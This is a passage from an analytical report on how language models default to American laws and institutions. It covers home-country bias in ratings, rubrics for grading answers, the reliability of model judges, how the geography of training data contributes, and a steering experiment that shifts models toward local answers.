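A correlation of 0.75 would therefore produce a slope of −0.25, the same as the reported average, even if the model had no bias for or against free countries. Cautious answers could have a similar effect. A model that always chose "Yes, somewhat" over "Yes, completely" would score at most 75 points on five-option questions, while the experts gave Norway about 92.

Weidmann and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern for democracy. Their models matched the experts best on countries where the experts agreed with one another, mostly rich democracies. So the evidence doesn't yet show that models are generally hardest on free countries.

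The press-freedom data could still reveal an American standard. Norway subsidises newspapers, which someone with an American idea of a free press might see as government interference. If models applied this standard, they should mark Norway down more in the economic category than on journalists' safety, and more than they mark down an equally free country without subsidies. The index publishes scores for each category, so researchers could check this.

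### Home countries and their leaders

The third distortion found in the press-freedom study is a home-country advantage. Five of the six models rated their developer's country more favourably than their other ratings would predict. The American models underrated the United States, but by less than they underrated other countries, while DeepSeek rated China nearly 20 points above the index. Mistral's result is unclear because the effect for France is small and positive in the paper's text but negative in its chart and appendix.

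The advantage sometimes extends beyond a model's home country. Qwen, a Chinese model, also rated the United States and the United Arab Emirates relatively well. With only four home countries, it is hard to tell whether a model rates its own country highly because it is home or for some other reason. A model that avoids extreme answers would overrate China regardless of where the model was made, because China's score on the index is so low. But avoiding extreme answers can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini and Falcon rated China relatively harshly.

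In March 2025, Chang, Weener and colleagues asked four models to rate six leaders for *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025), a study in a Harvard Kennedy School journal. The ratings covered domestic policy, international relations, human rights and the environment, on a scale from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). All four models rated Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelenskyy positively overall, and Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin negatively. Only DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping positively.

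A simple bias toward the home country's government does not explain these ratings. Both American models, GPT-4o and Grok, rated Trump negatively while he was president. The French model, Mistral, rated Macron no higher than the other models did. The Chinese model, DeepSeek, rated Xi higher than the other models did, especially in simplified Chinese, but it consistently rated Macron higher than Xi. Of the countries tested, it rated Taiwan and Japan highest, which does not match the Chinese government's views.

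DeepSeek's answers may reflect deliberate restrictions as well as training data. Chang and colleagues found that the model's reasoning before its answer included a note to acknowledge Xi's role in China's development "while avoiding commentary on domestic policies". Such a restriction can make a rating more favourable without changing the standard the model applies.

The model's positive ratings of Biden, Macron and Zelenskyy fit a general Western lean. They may also reflect a preference for particular policies, since a pro-American lean alone would not explain why it rated Biden well and Trump badly. Neither explanation depends on the model favoring American institutions for France.

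### Standards that are not American

A model that criticises Saudi Arabia for having no national elections may be applying an international standard rather than an American one. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights says that the authority of government rests on the will of the people, expressed in genuine elections. The United Nations adopted it in 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions, including Saudi Arabia's. The model that Durmus and colleagues tested had been trained partly on principles based on the Declaration, which may explain some of its agreement with Western opinion.

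This reply is right about many criticisms, but "human rights" can also be a label for American law. When Durmus and colleagues asked a model in Turkish about statements calling for violent protests, it answered that people should be free to make them because free expression is a fundamental human right. In the survey, 57 per cent of Turkish respondents said the government should be able to prevent such statements. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty on these rights, lets governments restrict speech to protect public order, while American law protects much more speech. The model's conclusion therefore fits American law better than the international right it cited, although this is a single answer from an old model.

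The most informative questions are those where American law and the Covenant differ.

| Judgement | American rule | The Covenant |
|---|---|---|
| "Germany violates free speech by banning incitement to racial hatred." | Protects such speech unless it is meant to cause imminent lawless action and likely to do so | Requires a ban (Article 20) |
| "The Netherlands denies people a fair trial because it has no juries." | Guarantees a jury for serious crimes | Requires an independent and impartial court, but no jury (Article 14) |
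| "Sweden is less democratic because voters do not elect the prime minister." | Elects the president separately from Congress | Requires genuine elections, but no separate vote for the head of government (Article 25) |

A model that makes these judgements in the name of universal rights is applying an American standard. The United States accepted the Covenant only with a reservation about Article 20, because the ban that article requires would conflict with American protection of speech.

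Saudi Arabia has not joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and China has signed but not ratified it. A model can still use the Covenant to assess these countries, but its answer should make clear which standard it is using and whether the country has agreed to it, so that readers can decide how much weight to give the criticism.

A model can also apply an international standard unevenly. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gave models descriptions of war crimes, genocide and other violations of international law, and changed only the names of the countries. Every model treated countries in conflict or political tension less evenly than fictional or uncontested ones, mostly in how it framed events and assigned responsibility. The models' arguments often differed even between fictional countries, so some of the unevenness is probably ordinary variation between answers.

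## How should answers be scored?

A description of COBRA is a good answer for someone in Ohio and a bad one for someone in Leeds. For someone who has not said where they live, it is a reasonable answer only if it makes clear that COBRA is American. Graders therefore need separate standards for questions that name a country, questions that contain only a location cue, and questions with neither.

### What counts as a good answer

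| Question | Good | Acceptable | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No country: "When is my tax return due?" | Asks for the country, or gives and labels the rules of a few likely countries | Gives one country's rules and says at the start which country it is | Gives one country's rules without saying so |
| Cue only: "I earned £40,000. When is my tax return due?" | Gives the British rules and says that they are British | Asks for the country | Gives another country's rules |
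| Named: "I live in Leeds. When is my tax return due?" | Gives the British rules correctly | Admits uncertainty and points to the official source | Gives another country's rules, or gets the British ones wrong |

The standards for questions that don't name a country largely follow Wang and Suresh. If a model has to answer before it can ask for the location, they recommend that it briefly outline several countries' rules or state at the beginning which country it is assuming.

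A model doesn't always need to ask which country a question is about. A prompt in *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) instructs a model to ask only if at least two plausible readings lead to different answers that it can reliably give. By that rule, a model can answer "Monday" if someone asks in German when the working week starts, because the answer is the same in all the German-speaking countries. The rule needs an addition for models that know only one country's law well. Asking which country the user means wouldn't help such a model much, so it should give the law it knows and name the country.

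Whether a model should ask which country the user means or compare countries depends on how many the question could refer to. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) gives the example of a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. Reading out a short menu is easy, but with a long one it may be quicker to ask what the customer likes. In *AQuA* (2026), a study of ambiguous questions about images, people mostly answered directly when the meaning was obvious, listed the possibilities when there were few and asked for clarification when there were many. They agreed less about when to switch from listing to asking. Graders should therefore give equal marks for a clarifying question and a short comparison.

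An answer that compares countries has to label each item with the country it applies to. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) describes a variant of its method that lists several answers without saying which reading of the question each one fits. A user who asks for the tax filing deadline and gets "15 April, 31 January or 31 July" still doesn't know when to file.

Graders also have to decide whether the language of a question counts as a clue to the user's location. Mor-Lan and colleagues expect a question in French to get an answer that fits a French-speaking country. Wang and Suresh object, because language can mislead a model about where the user lives. A fair compromise is to accept a guess based on language if the answer names the guessed country.

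These standards cover only the choice of country, so answers also need a separate score for usefulness. A model that answered every question with "Rules vary by country" would never assume the wrong country, but it should lose marks for usefulness. So should a model that asks where the user lives after the user has said "Leeds".

In practice, models have seldom asked for clarification. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models, the newest of them GPT-4.1, on 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones. When given the questions to answer, even the models most likely to ask for clarification did so for only about 5 per cent of the ambiguous ones, and less often if they had relevant passages to read. The models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some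 of that recognition came from a general tendency to label questions ambiguous. A test should still score how a model responds to a question, because asking it whether the question is ambiguous would make it seem more careful than it is.

Checking that an answer's citations support its claims doesn't show whether the answer covers the right country. A report could cite the IRS accurately throughout and still be useless to someone asking about tax in the UK. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from questions for "deep research" agents, which search the web and write long reports. Without details of scope, such as the place or period, the reports met the original need less well. But the share of cited documents that supported the claims changed by only −2.9 and −0.5 percentage points in the two agents for which the researchers could check it,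 and neither change was statistically significant.

### WildSEEK's test of real questions

Ceron and colleagues come closest to showing how often models default to the United States in everyday use. Their dataset, WildSEEK, contains about 3,000 questions in English from four collections of real chatbot conversations. They gave questions to GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without web search. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, graded the answers in three steps:

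1. Look for signs of a country in the question. A US state, a W-2 tax form or Medicare points to the United States, while the NHS or Universal Credit points to another country. Without such a sign, the country is unknown.
2. If the country is unknown, look for American agencies, laws, licences or sums of money that the answer presents as the norm, such as deposit insurance of $250,000.
3. Fail the answer if it contains any of these, unless it prominently says that they are American or tells the user to check local rules.

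One of the researchers' examples is the question "Do government agencies hire appraisal trainees?" The answer listed the IRS, the Army Corps of Engineers and other American employers, and recommended the US government's jobs website.

The table gives the percentage of answers that failed. Factual questions have a single answer that users can verify, while analytical ones call for advice, instructions, comparison or judgement.

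| Model | Factual, no search | Analytical, no search | Factual, with search | Analytical, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 10.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.2 | 13.4 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.6 | 9.5 | 21.0 | 20.6 |

Models failed on 9.1 per cent of questions without search and 13.1 per cent with it. The kind of question made little difference. Search lowered Gemini's failure rate but roughly doubled the rates of the other two models. Ceron and colleagues report no significant effect for those two, but they tested only whether search reduced failures, so their test could not have detected an increase. Claude's rise from about 10 to 21 per cent would be hard to explain by chance, even with only a few hundred questions.

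OpenAI's server can insert an American location when search is on, which may explain some of GPT-5.4's increase. Testers should therefore set the location themselves or record what the provider adds.

In the paper's text, the researchers list sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) among the clearest improvements with search, but their table shows its failure rate rising from 9.0 to 19.1 per cent. The text and the table both show that failures on American bias increased.

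The 9 per cent rate is a share of all questions, including many whose answers are the same everywhere, so it may understate how often models fail when the answer depends on the country. Of the questions that the researchers labelled by subject, only about 6 per cent were legal, 23 per cent were economic or financial, and 14 per cent concerned morals and religion. If the right answer depended on the country in, say, 30 per cent of all questions, and all the failures were among these, the failure rate for them would be about 30 per cent.

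This probably helps explain why GPT-5.4 failed on only 3 to 5 per cent of WildSEEK questions without search but gave American answers to 25 per cent of Wang and Suresh's English prompts. Their prompts were all about public rules and services, and the 25 per cent includes openly American answers and the tests that demanded a single answer.

The rubric is too lenient in some places. An answer that describes COBRA at length passes if it tells the user to check local rules, even if it never says that COBRA is American. The rubric also omits wrong-country errors. An answer can fail only when the user's country is unknown, so if someone mentions the NHS and the model describes American insurance, the answer neither passes nor fails.

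The cues also work badly for some users, such as Australians who mention Medicare, because the US has a program with the same name. The rubric treats any currency other than the dollar as a sign of another country, which doesn't help identify Canadians, Australians and New Zealanders, whose currencies are also called dollars.

### How far can the grades be trusted?

Two of the researchers graded a sample of answers by hand. Their agreement on American bias, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.28 before they discussed their disagreements and 0.40 afterwards. On the four other criteria for which they report kappa, it was between 0.80 and 1 after discussion.

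Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most answers, if failures are rare. The sample seems to have included 31 answers graded for American bias. If each rater had failed five of them, a kappa of 0.40 would mean that they agreed on about 26 of the 31. But they would have failed only two or three of the same answers, which is too little agreement to measure a failure rate well.

Graders must make several judgements at once to apply the rubric. For example, "appraisal trainee" weakly suggests an American writer, since a British writer would more likely say "trainee surveyor". A grader who notices this could pass the answer that lists American employers. Graders could also disagree about whether a warning in the last paragraph appears "prominently".

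Graders would probably agree more often if they first recorded simple facts: which countries the question points to, which country's rules the answer gives, and whether and where the answer names that country. The tester could then work out passes and failures from these labels. Wang and Suresh mainly asked whose rules an answer used, and their kappa was 0.78.

Telling graders where the user lives should also help. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators made-up details about the person asking a vague question. Their agreement rose by 3 to 10 percentage points, and in some comparisons they preferred a different model. A tester could apply this method to countries by having graders mark the same answer once for a user in Leeds and once for a user in Ohio.

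#### Checking the model judge

The published scores for GPT-5.4 mini as a judge of American bias allow a rough reconstruction of its mistakes. If the researchers averaged precision and recall over passes and failures, the scores fit a sample with five real failures and 26 passes. The judge would have caught four of the failures but also failed four answers that the human graders had passed, so half of its failing grades would be false alarms.

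Testers can correct a measured rate for such mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula from 1978, which for failure rates becomes:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the reconstruction, the false-alarm rate is 4/26, or 15.4 per cent, and the detection rate is 4/5, or 80 per cent. For answers without search, the formula gives (9.1 − 15.4)/(80 − 15.4), or about −10 per cent, which is impossible. The judge must therefore have had a lower false-alarm rate in the full test than in the sample. Four false alarms in 26 answers are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 6 to 34 per cent. At 6 per cent, the corrected failure rate would be about 4 per cent, less than half the published figure. The real rate may not be 4 per cent, but 31 answers are far too few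 to validate the judge, especially when the human graders disagreed so often.

Comparing answers with and without search is somewhat safer, because false alarms would raise both rates, but only if the judge is equally strict with both kinds of answer. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against checking a judge once and then applying the same correction to every model. Answers written with search may, for example, mention more agencies and so cause more false alarms.

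A proper correction takes a lot of human grading. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, it took about 200 human-graded answers to get an interval narrower than ten percentage points. In experiments in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the 1978 formula gave almost useless intervals, 76 to 96 points wide, while a newer method gave intervals of 35 to 44 points. But Lee and colleagues show that newer methods can be biased if the answers people grade differ from the rest of the test. Testers should therefore have people grade a random sample from each model and condition.

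#### When the judge shares the default

A language model used as a judge may also have the same bias that the tester wants to measure. It might treat at-will employment, the American rule that an employer can dismiss people without giving a reason, as a general principle of employment law. Wang and Suresh said they used human annotators because of this risk.

Using a second model as a judge doesn't remove the risk, because both models may have the same default. Mor-Lan and colleagues' two judges ranked models almost identically on American bias, but this agreement doesn't show that the judges were right. Ceron and colleagues also tried Qwen3.6-27B as a judge, and its published scores on American bias were identical to those of GPT-5.4 mini.

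A better check is to give the judge pairs of answers that differ only in the country. One might tell the user to contact the IRS and the other the *Finanzamt*, a German tax office, and neither would name the country. A judge that marks only the German version wrong probably treats American institutions as the default. Testers can also give the judge the correct rule for each country, so that it only has to check the answer against a list.

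The list must also be free of American assumptions. *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark* (Hisada, Endo and colleagues, 2025) used a model to check whether HealthBench was suitable for use in Japan. The model rated most of the conversations as directly usable, but only 39 per cent of the marking criteria. The figures for criteria add up to 5,000, the number of conversations, so the model seems to have rated each conversation's criteria as a set, and one unsuitable criterion may have counted against the whole set. Even so, translating a question is much easier than adapting its marking criteria to another country.

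### Separating ignorance from substitution

A small test can estimate how often a model lacks the British rule and how often it has the rule but gives the American one. The numbers in this example are invented.

A tester writes 100 questions on which British and American rules differ, and names the country in each. The model answers 80 correctly, so it has the information it needs for those. The tester then asks those 80 again in two versions, one that names the country and one that gives only a cue, such as a sum in pounds.

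| Answer | Country named again | Cue only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct British rule | 75 | 58 |
| American rule | 1 | 13 |
| Another country's rule | 1 | 2 |
| Asked, compared countries or stayed general | 1 | 5 |
| Other mistake | 2 | 2 |

When the tester gave only a cue to the country instead of its name, 13 of the 80 answers applied American institutions. The tester also asked the questions again with the country named. This repeat is necessary because the tester chose questions the model had answered correctly once, and some of those answers were lucky, so a few would go wrong the second time whatever the wording. Only one answer applied American institutions in the repeat, so removing the name accounts for about 12 of the 13. In those cases the model had the right rule and failed to use it.

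The model got the other 20 questions wrong even with the country named. Suppose seven of those wrong answers match the American rule. As with LocQA, some matches could be coincidence. To estimate how many, the tester can pick another country's rule at random for each question and see how often it is the same as the American one. If this happens 15 per cent of the time, three of the 20 should match by chance. Seven or more would match by chance only about 2 per cent of the time, so the model seems to favour the American rule when it doesn't know the British one.

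That baseline assumes that every wrong answer comes from some country's law. If the model made up some of its answers, fewer than three should match, and the preference for American rules would be stronger than it looks. The tester should leave out yes-or-no questions, because every wrong answer to one matches the American rule. Counting matches with other countries' rules also helps. If seven wrong answers match the American rule and six match the Canadian one, the model may be drawing on North American rules in general.

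The overall result combines two problems that a single accuracy score would not separate. In about 12 of 100 questions with only a cue, the model has learned the rule but doesn't apply it. In about four more, it seems to lack the rule and use an American one instead.

### Controls

Testers should ask the same questions on behalf of users in the United States, because only those users would reveal a model that does well with British users by giving everyone British rules. This control also catches overcorrection, such as answering someone in Ohio with a survey of five countries. American users can also get answers that don't fit their country. When Veselovsky and colleagues asked about American names and cities in English, models did noticeably better if the question said the user lived in the United States.

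Graders should record every country whose institutions an answer assumes. WildSEEK's rubric covers only American defaults, so an answer that applied British or Chinese rules without saying so could pass. Graders using that rubric would have found almost no problem with the answers to Wang and Suresh's Chinese prompts, although about half of them used China's rules.

Tests in several languages need another control, because a model may do badly in Hindi simply because its Hindi is weak. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) separates the two by asking both local and culturally neutral questions, in English and in the local language. Suppose a model gets 65 per cent of questions about Indian rules right in English and 60 per cent in Hindi, while on neutral questions it drops from 85 to 70 per cent:

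advantage of Hindi for local knowledge = (60 − 65) − (70 − 85) = 10 points

These figures are also invented. The model scores lower on questions about India when they are asked in Hindi, but the drop is smaller than its weaker Hindi would predict. The study found this kind of local-language advantage in nearly all its tests, which covered 13 places and about 80 models. A low score in the local language is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks local knowledge.

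### Margins of error

Chatbots can answer the same question differently each time, so testers should ask each one several times. Repeated answers add less information than new questions do. If a model gives the American tax deadline once, it will probably do so again, and the tenth answer says little about how it handles sick pay. For *n* answers with *m* answers per question, the effective number of independent answers is roughly:

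effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here ρ measures how similar answers to the same question are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 100 questions, ten answers to each and a ρ of 0.6, the 1,000 answers give about as much information as 156 independent answers. An interval calculated as if all 1,000 were independent would be about two and a half times too narrow.

To avoid this, testers can do as Wang and Suresh did and resample whole questions and whole models, each with all its answers.

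Even a careful test with 100 questions is imprecise. In the invented example, 13 of 80 answers were American, a rate of 16 per cent with a 95 per cent interval from about 10 to 26 per cent. That is enough to show the model has a problem, but not to rank it against a similar model. Distinguishing a rate of 16 per cent from one of 12 per cent would take more than a thousand questions for each model, or somewhat fewer if both models answered the same ones.

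Asking one or two models more questions won't show how models in general behave. Wang and Suresh recalculated their results after leaving out one model or one subject at a time. Among the American-developed models with no system prompt, China's rules appeared 42.5 percentage points more often in Chinese than in English. This gap ranged from 41 to 44 points when a subject was left out, and from 33 to 54 when a model was left out. Testing more models would have made that estimate more reliable than adding more subjects would have.

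## Where does the default come from?

The default probably has more than one source. Text from the web gives models a strong association between English words for institutions and the United States, and later training changes how often that association appears in answers. Experiments support parts of this account, but nobody has yet traced a model's choice of American rules to one stage of its development. Wang and Suresh offer several possible explanations for their results, each with different predictions, but say that their audit can't separate them.

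| Possible cause | What it predicts | Have researchers changed it and measured the effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Base models already lean towards the United States | Yes, in small models trained on news, but without measuring an American default |
| Instruction tuning and preference ratings | The lean appears or grows after the base model's later training | Yes, for other biases, but not for the choice of a country's rules |
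| Wording and language of the question | The same model picks another country when someone rephrases or translates the question | Yes, repeatedly |
| Hidden provider instructions | The default disappears when researchers run a model themselves | Only partly |

The models that Wang and Suresh ran themselves showed that hidden instructions are not the main cause. The other three causes can all operate at the same time.

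### How American is the training text?

Most pretraining collections start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. About 45 per cent of its documents are in English, according to both *Quantifying Geospatial in the Common Crawl Corpus* (2024) and Fernandez de Landa and colleagues' figures for a 2025 snapshot. Hindi has about 600 million speakers but makes up 0.2 per cent of the documents.

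Developers then filter the archive, which can raise the English share a great deal. FineWeb, an open collection of 15 trillion tokens (words and parts of words), contains only English text. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) lists the English share of training text as about 93 per cent for GPT-3 and 90 per cent for Llama 2 and Claude 2. About 8 per cent of Llama 3's training text was in other languages, and the rest included code and mathematics as well as English. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

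It is harder to establish how much of the English text is American, and web addresses are little help. In the Common Crawl study, only 2.3 per cent of documents came from .uk addresses and over 45 per cent came from .com, which anyone can use but American sites generally choose over .us.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) looked up where 175,000 pages from C4, a widely used collection of English web text, were hosted. It found that 51.3 per cent were on servers in the United States. For every 1,000 pages hosted there, 34 were hosted in India, one in the Philippines, and fewer than one each in Pakistan and Nigeria, although these four countries have the largest English-speaking populations after the United States. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found a similar pattern in five collections. But a Nigerian newspaper may rent a server in Virginia, so these figures probably overstate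 how much of the text is American.

Nayeem and Rafiei counted how often 1,813 pairs of American and British spellings, including words that end in -ize or -ise, appear in training data. In pretraining sources, the American share was 73 per cent for Wikipedia, 75 per cent for C4 and 87 per cent for a collection of books. In 21 public datasets for instruction tuning and preference training, it was 76 per cent. Both stages of training therefore draw on similarly American English, so an American lean in a finished model could come from either.

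Spelling shows roughly where a writer learned English, but not which country the text is about. A London newspaper's report on the US Supreme Court counts as British by this measure. None of these studies counted how often English texts about taxes, courts or benefits describe the American systems, which is the figure that matters most here.

### From a word to a country

Suppose a base model has to continue "The constitution was signed in". What it has learned from its training text can be described roughly as:

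P(1787 | words) = sum over countries of P(country | words) × P(1787 | country, words)

If the words include "Bundestag", nearly all the probability in the first factor goes to Germany, and 1787 becomes unlikely. If they contain no cue, that factor depends on how often similar words appeared in texts about each country. Wang and Suresh suggest this is how English terms such as "income tax", "labor union" and "constitutional right" come to predict American institutions, and how their Chinese equivalents come to predict China's. This explanation fits their results well but remains a hypothesis, because they didn't count these pairings in any training text.

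The default to American institutions could easily be stronger than the American share of the training text would suggest. People who write for readers in their own country seldom name it. An American journalist writes "the Supreme Court", while someone writing in English about Germany usually writes "Germany's constitutional court". Suppose 55 per cent of English texts about constitutions concern the United States, and 80 per cent of those leave out the country, compared with 40 per cent of the others. The United States would then account for 71 per cent of the texts that name no country, and a question that names no country most resembles those texts.

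A setting called temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less likely word, can widen the gap further. At temperature *T*, a word with probability *p* gets a weight of *p* to the power of 1/*T*, and the software rescales the weights to add up to 1. If American and British continuations have probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, a temperature of 1 preserves that split. At 0.1, the temperature in Wang and Suresh's audit, the model would choose the American continuation about 98 per cent of the time. A moderate lean in the text can become an almost constant default even without any effect from later training.

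### Experiments on pretraining

The best way to test the role of pretraining is to train models that differ only in their training text. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained pairs of small models on the same English-language news articles. For only one model in each pair, they added each article's web address, country and continent before the title.

They then asked 1,700 questions such as "Which agency releases census numbers?", each for two countries with different answers. The prompt supplied the country. The researchers counted how often a model favoured the right answer for both countries:

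| Model size | Trained without location labels (%) | Trained with location labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.4 | 24.1 |

Since everything else was the same, the labels probably caused the improvement. But the improvement was small, and each comparison used only one pair of trained models, so chance differences between training runs could account for some of it. Making the model larger helped much more.

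Mukherjee and colleagues also trained models on news from a single continent. Each model predicted unseen articles from its own continent better than articles from the others. This is direct evidence that the geographical mix of the training text affects what a model predicts. They did not test whether changing the amount of American news changes which country a model defaults to, so the experiment supports the pretraining explanation but does not measure how much of the default comes from pretraining.

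### What later training changes

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, provided early evidence that later training affects which countries' opinions a model reflects. They compared nine models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families at different stages of training, using 245 survey questions answered by people in seven countries. The base version of Llama 2 was 2.5 percentage points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion, while the chat version was 3.5 points closer to American opinion. The chat version also moved closer to American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan and China, but not significantly relative to opinion in Germany or Australia, so the shift was towards Western opinion in general.

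Tuning also improved models' performance most with American speakers. In one test, models read the transcript of a game in which one player gave another hints about a secret word, and had to guess the word. The base versions did about equally badly with American, Indian and Nigerian players. One tuned version of Mistral improved by 36 points for Americans, 28 for Nigerians and 20 for Indians.

Preference ratings are a plausible source of the default. A rater in Ohio may well prefer an answer that gives the federal tax deadline to one that asks which country the user means. Ryan and colleagues found a related bias in the reward model used to train Starling, a chat model. This reward model, which scored answers during training in place of human raters, ranked the United States above every country but Morocco across 554 questions such as which country has the best flag. Its rankings also closely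 matched those of Americans in Gallup polls. But Starling did not acquire these rankings, and its own stayed close to those of the other Mistral models, probably because its training included few questions about countries. If so, a biased rater or reward model affects a model only to the extent that the training examples touch on the subject.

#### More Japanese than American

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared eight base models with their tuned versions on open questions in English about culture, politics and daily life. They conclude that regional preferences come mainly from later training, which concentrates answers on the United States and Japan. Their averages support this conclusion for Japan but not for the United States. The base models gave no usable answer to 243 of the 1,320 questions, and the tuned models to only 13. Raw counts therefore make the tuned models look more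 American than they are, which the table corrects for.

| Country | Mentions per 100 answered questions, base | Mentions per 100 answered questions, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 14 | 26 |
| United States | 28 | 26 |
| India | 14 | 7 |
| China | 6 | 7 |

By this measure, mentions of Japan rose in seven of the eight pairs, while mentions of the United States rose in only three. The largest increase for the United States was in Mistral, from 12 to 44 per 100 answered questions.

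In the OLMo models, whose developers publish versions from several training stages, the change happens mainly during supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the number of answers that mentioned the United States rose from 97 to 520 at this stage, and then only to 566. In OLMo 3 of the same size, the number that mentioned Japan rose from 35 to 395 at this stage, while the number that mentioned the United States barely changed. The two generations come from the same developer but moved towards different countries, which suggests that the particular training examples matter a great deal.

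A tuned model is its base model plus further training, so comparing the two gives good evidence that the later stages changed its behaviour, but doesn't show which training examples were responsible. The prompts also differed, because the base models needed sample answers to show them the format. When the researchers gave three tuned OLMo models the same prompts as the base versions, the main preferences remained.

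#### Two results that seem to conflict

Bladon and Bent found an even sharper change in favouritism after tuning. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 showed no clear preference for or against China in disputes between two countries, while the tuned version favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1. The researchers acknowledge that their multiple-choice questions may not reveal a preference that a base model already has. Mor-Lan and colleagues likewise found that American answers rose after instruction tuning.

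*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) points instead to pretraining. It is the stronger kind of experiment because the researchers finetuned the models themselves, training base models, including Mistral and Llama 2, on different instruction datasets. They then measured cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. Nobody seems to have run this experiment on which country's rules a model applies.

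The findings are easier to reconcile if pretraining and later training create different biases. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) studied biases in general. It found that the total share of bias rose from 17.8 per cent in a pretrained model to 35.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 51.5 per cent at the end of training. About 10 points of the total were "deep" bias, which was present from the start and hardly changed. The later stages mostly added "shallow" bias. The American default could be a similar mixture, in which later examples strengthen, weaken or redirect an association learned from the web.

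### Why models don't use what they know

To find out why models leave local knowledge unused, Veselovsky and colleagues examined the internals of Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. It processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers that represents the text so far.

The researchers gave the model an English question that asked which of two names, one American and one Russian, such as George and Sergey, was more common "here". They then ran the model on the Russian translation and copied the activations from one layer of that run into the same layer of the English run. The options were labelled 1 and 2 in English but A and B in Russian, so if the English run answered with the number for Sergey, the copied layer had carried over the idea of Russia and not just a finished answer. This happened mainly when the copied layer was between 23 and 30 of 42. The effect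 was weaker when only the language indicated the country than when the prompt said where the user lived.

They could also produce the effect without a second question. They averaged the model's internal numbers over many prompts that said "I live in Turkey", for example, and subtracted the average for prompts without that sentence. Adding the difference, called a steering vector, to a later run made Turkish answers more common:

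steered numbers = original numbers + α × steering vector

Here α sets the strength. A negative α made answers more American. The table shows the percentage of local answers when each question offered one American and one local option.

| Country | Language only | With steering | Country stated in the prompt | Share of the gap that steering closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62 | 78 | 88 | 60 |
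| France | 60 | 67 | 90 | 25 |
| Russia | 55 | 74 | 86 | 63 |
| Turkey | 56 | 70 | 91 | 40 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so asking in the local language did little better than chance. Stating the country raised the figure to between 86 and 91 per cent. The model had most of the local facts but failed to select them when only the language indicated the country. In the earlier formula, steering changes the probability of each country but not what the model has learned about it.

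A vector calculated from questions about names also improved answers about cities, so it carried something more general than a list of names. An average of the vectors for other countries helped too, though less. That average might simply have meant "not American", since the alternative answer was always American. A check using questions whose options came from several cultures showed a similar improvement.

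This is some of the clearest causal evidence available, but it concerns how a trained model uses its knowledge, not how training produced the default. It is also unknown whether the same vector would shift a model's answer from COBRA to the NHS.

### Is the default always American?

Small changes in wording can change the country a model names. In *Geography According to ChatGPT*, Janowicz, Mai and colleagues (2026) sent GPT-5.1 the request "Name a country, please" 200 times, and it answered Japan 168 times. When they changed the request to "Please name a country", it answered Canada 104 times. GPT-4.1 answered Brazil 190 times out of 200. Neither model defaulted to the United States.

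Models default to American examples in some categories but not others. Janowicz and colleagues cite a study in which all 11 models named the San Diego Zoo when asked for a zoo and ten named the Everglades when asked for a wetland, but eight usually named Paris when asked for a city.

They argue that the frequency of countries in the training text can't readily explain why two versions of one request, or two models from one company, give such different results. This is a fair objection to the simplest version of the pretraining account, but the temperature was 0.3, which magnifies small differences. Only Japan and Canada appeared at that setting, and reversing the temperature formula suggests that the model's underlying probability for Japan was about 62 per cent with the first wording and 49 per cent with the second. That is still a strange effect of moving the word "please", but it is much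 smaller than the fall from 168 answers to 96.

Japan also led in Fernandez de Landa and colleagues' main test. When answering in English, the eight models referred to Japan in 27 per cent of cases and to the United States in 19 per cent. Across all languages, when the researchers excluded countries where the language of the question is official, Japan led on most subjects but ranked third or fourth on politics and history.

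Naming a country as an example is a different task from working out where a user lives. A model may choose Japan as an example for a question about family values and still assume that someone who asks about a tax return is American. Wang and Suresh's results suggest that the preference for Japan doesn't extend to institutions. With no system prompt, only about 1 per cent of the answers to English questions used the rules of a country other than the United States or China.

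## What does it cost users, and what reduces it?

An answer based on another country's rules does harm only if someone acts on it and cannot easily undo the result. Suppose a woman in Munich asks a chatbot how long she has to challenge her dismissal, and it tells her 180 days. That is the basic American time limit for filing a discrimination complaint with the federal agency that handles them. In Germany, an employee normally has three weeks after receiving written notice to file a claim with the labour court, and after that the dismissal usually stands. If she trusts the answer, she will probably miss the deadline.

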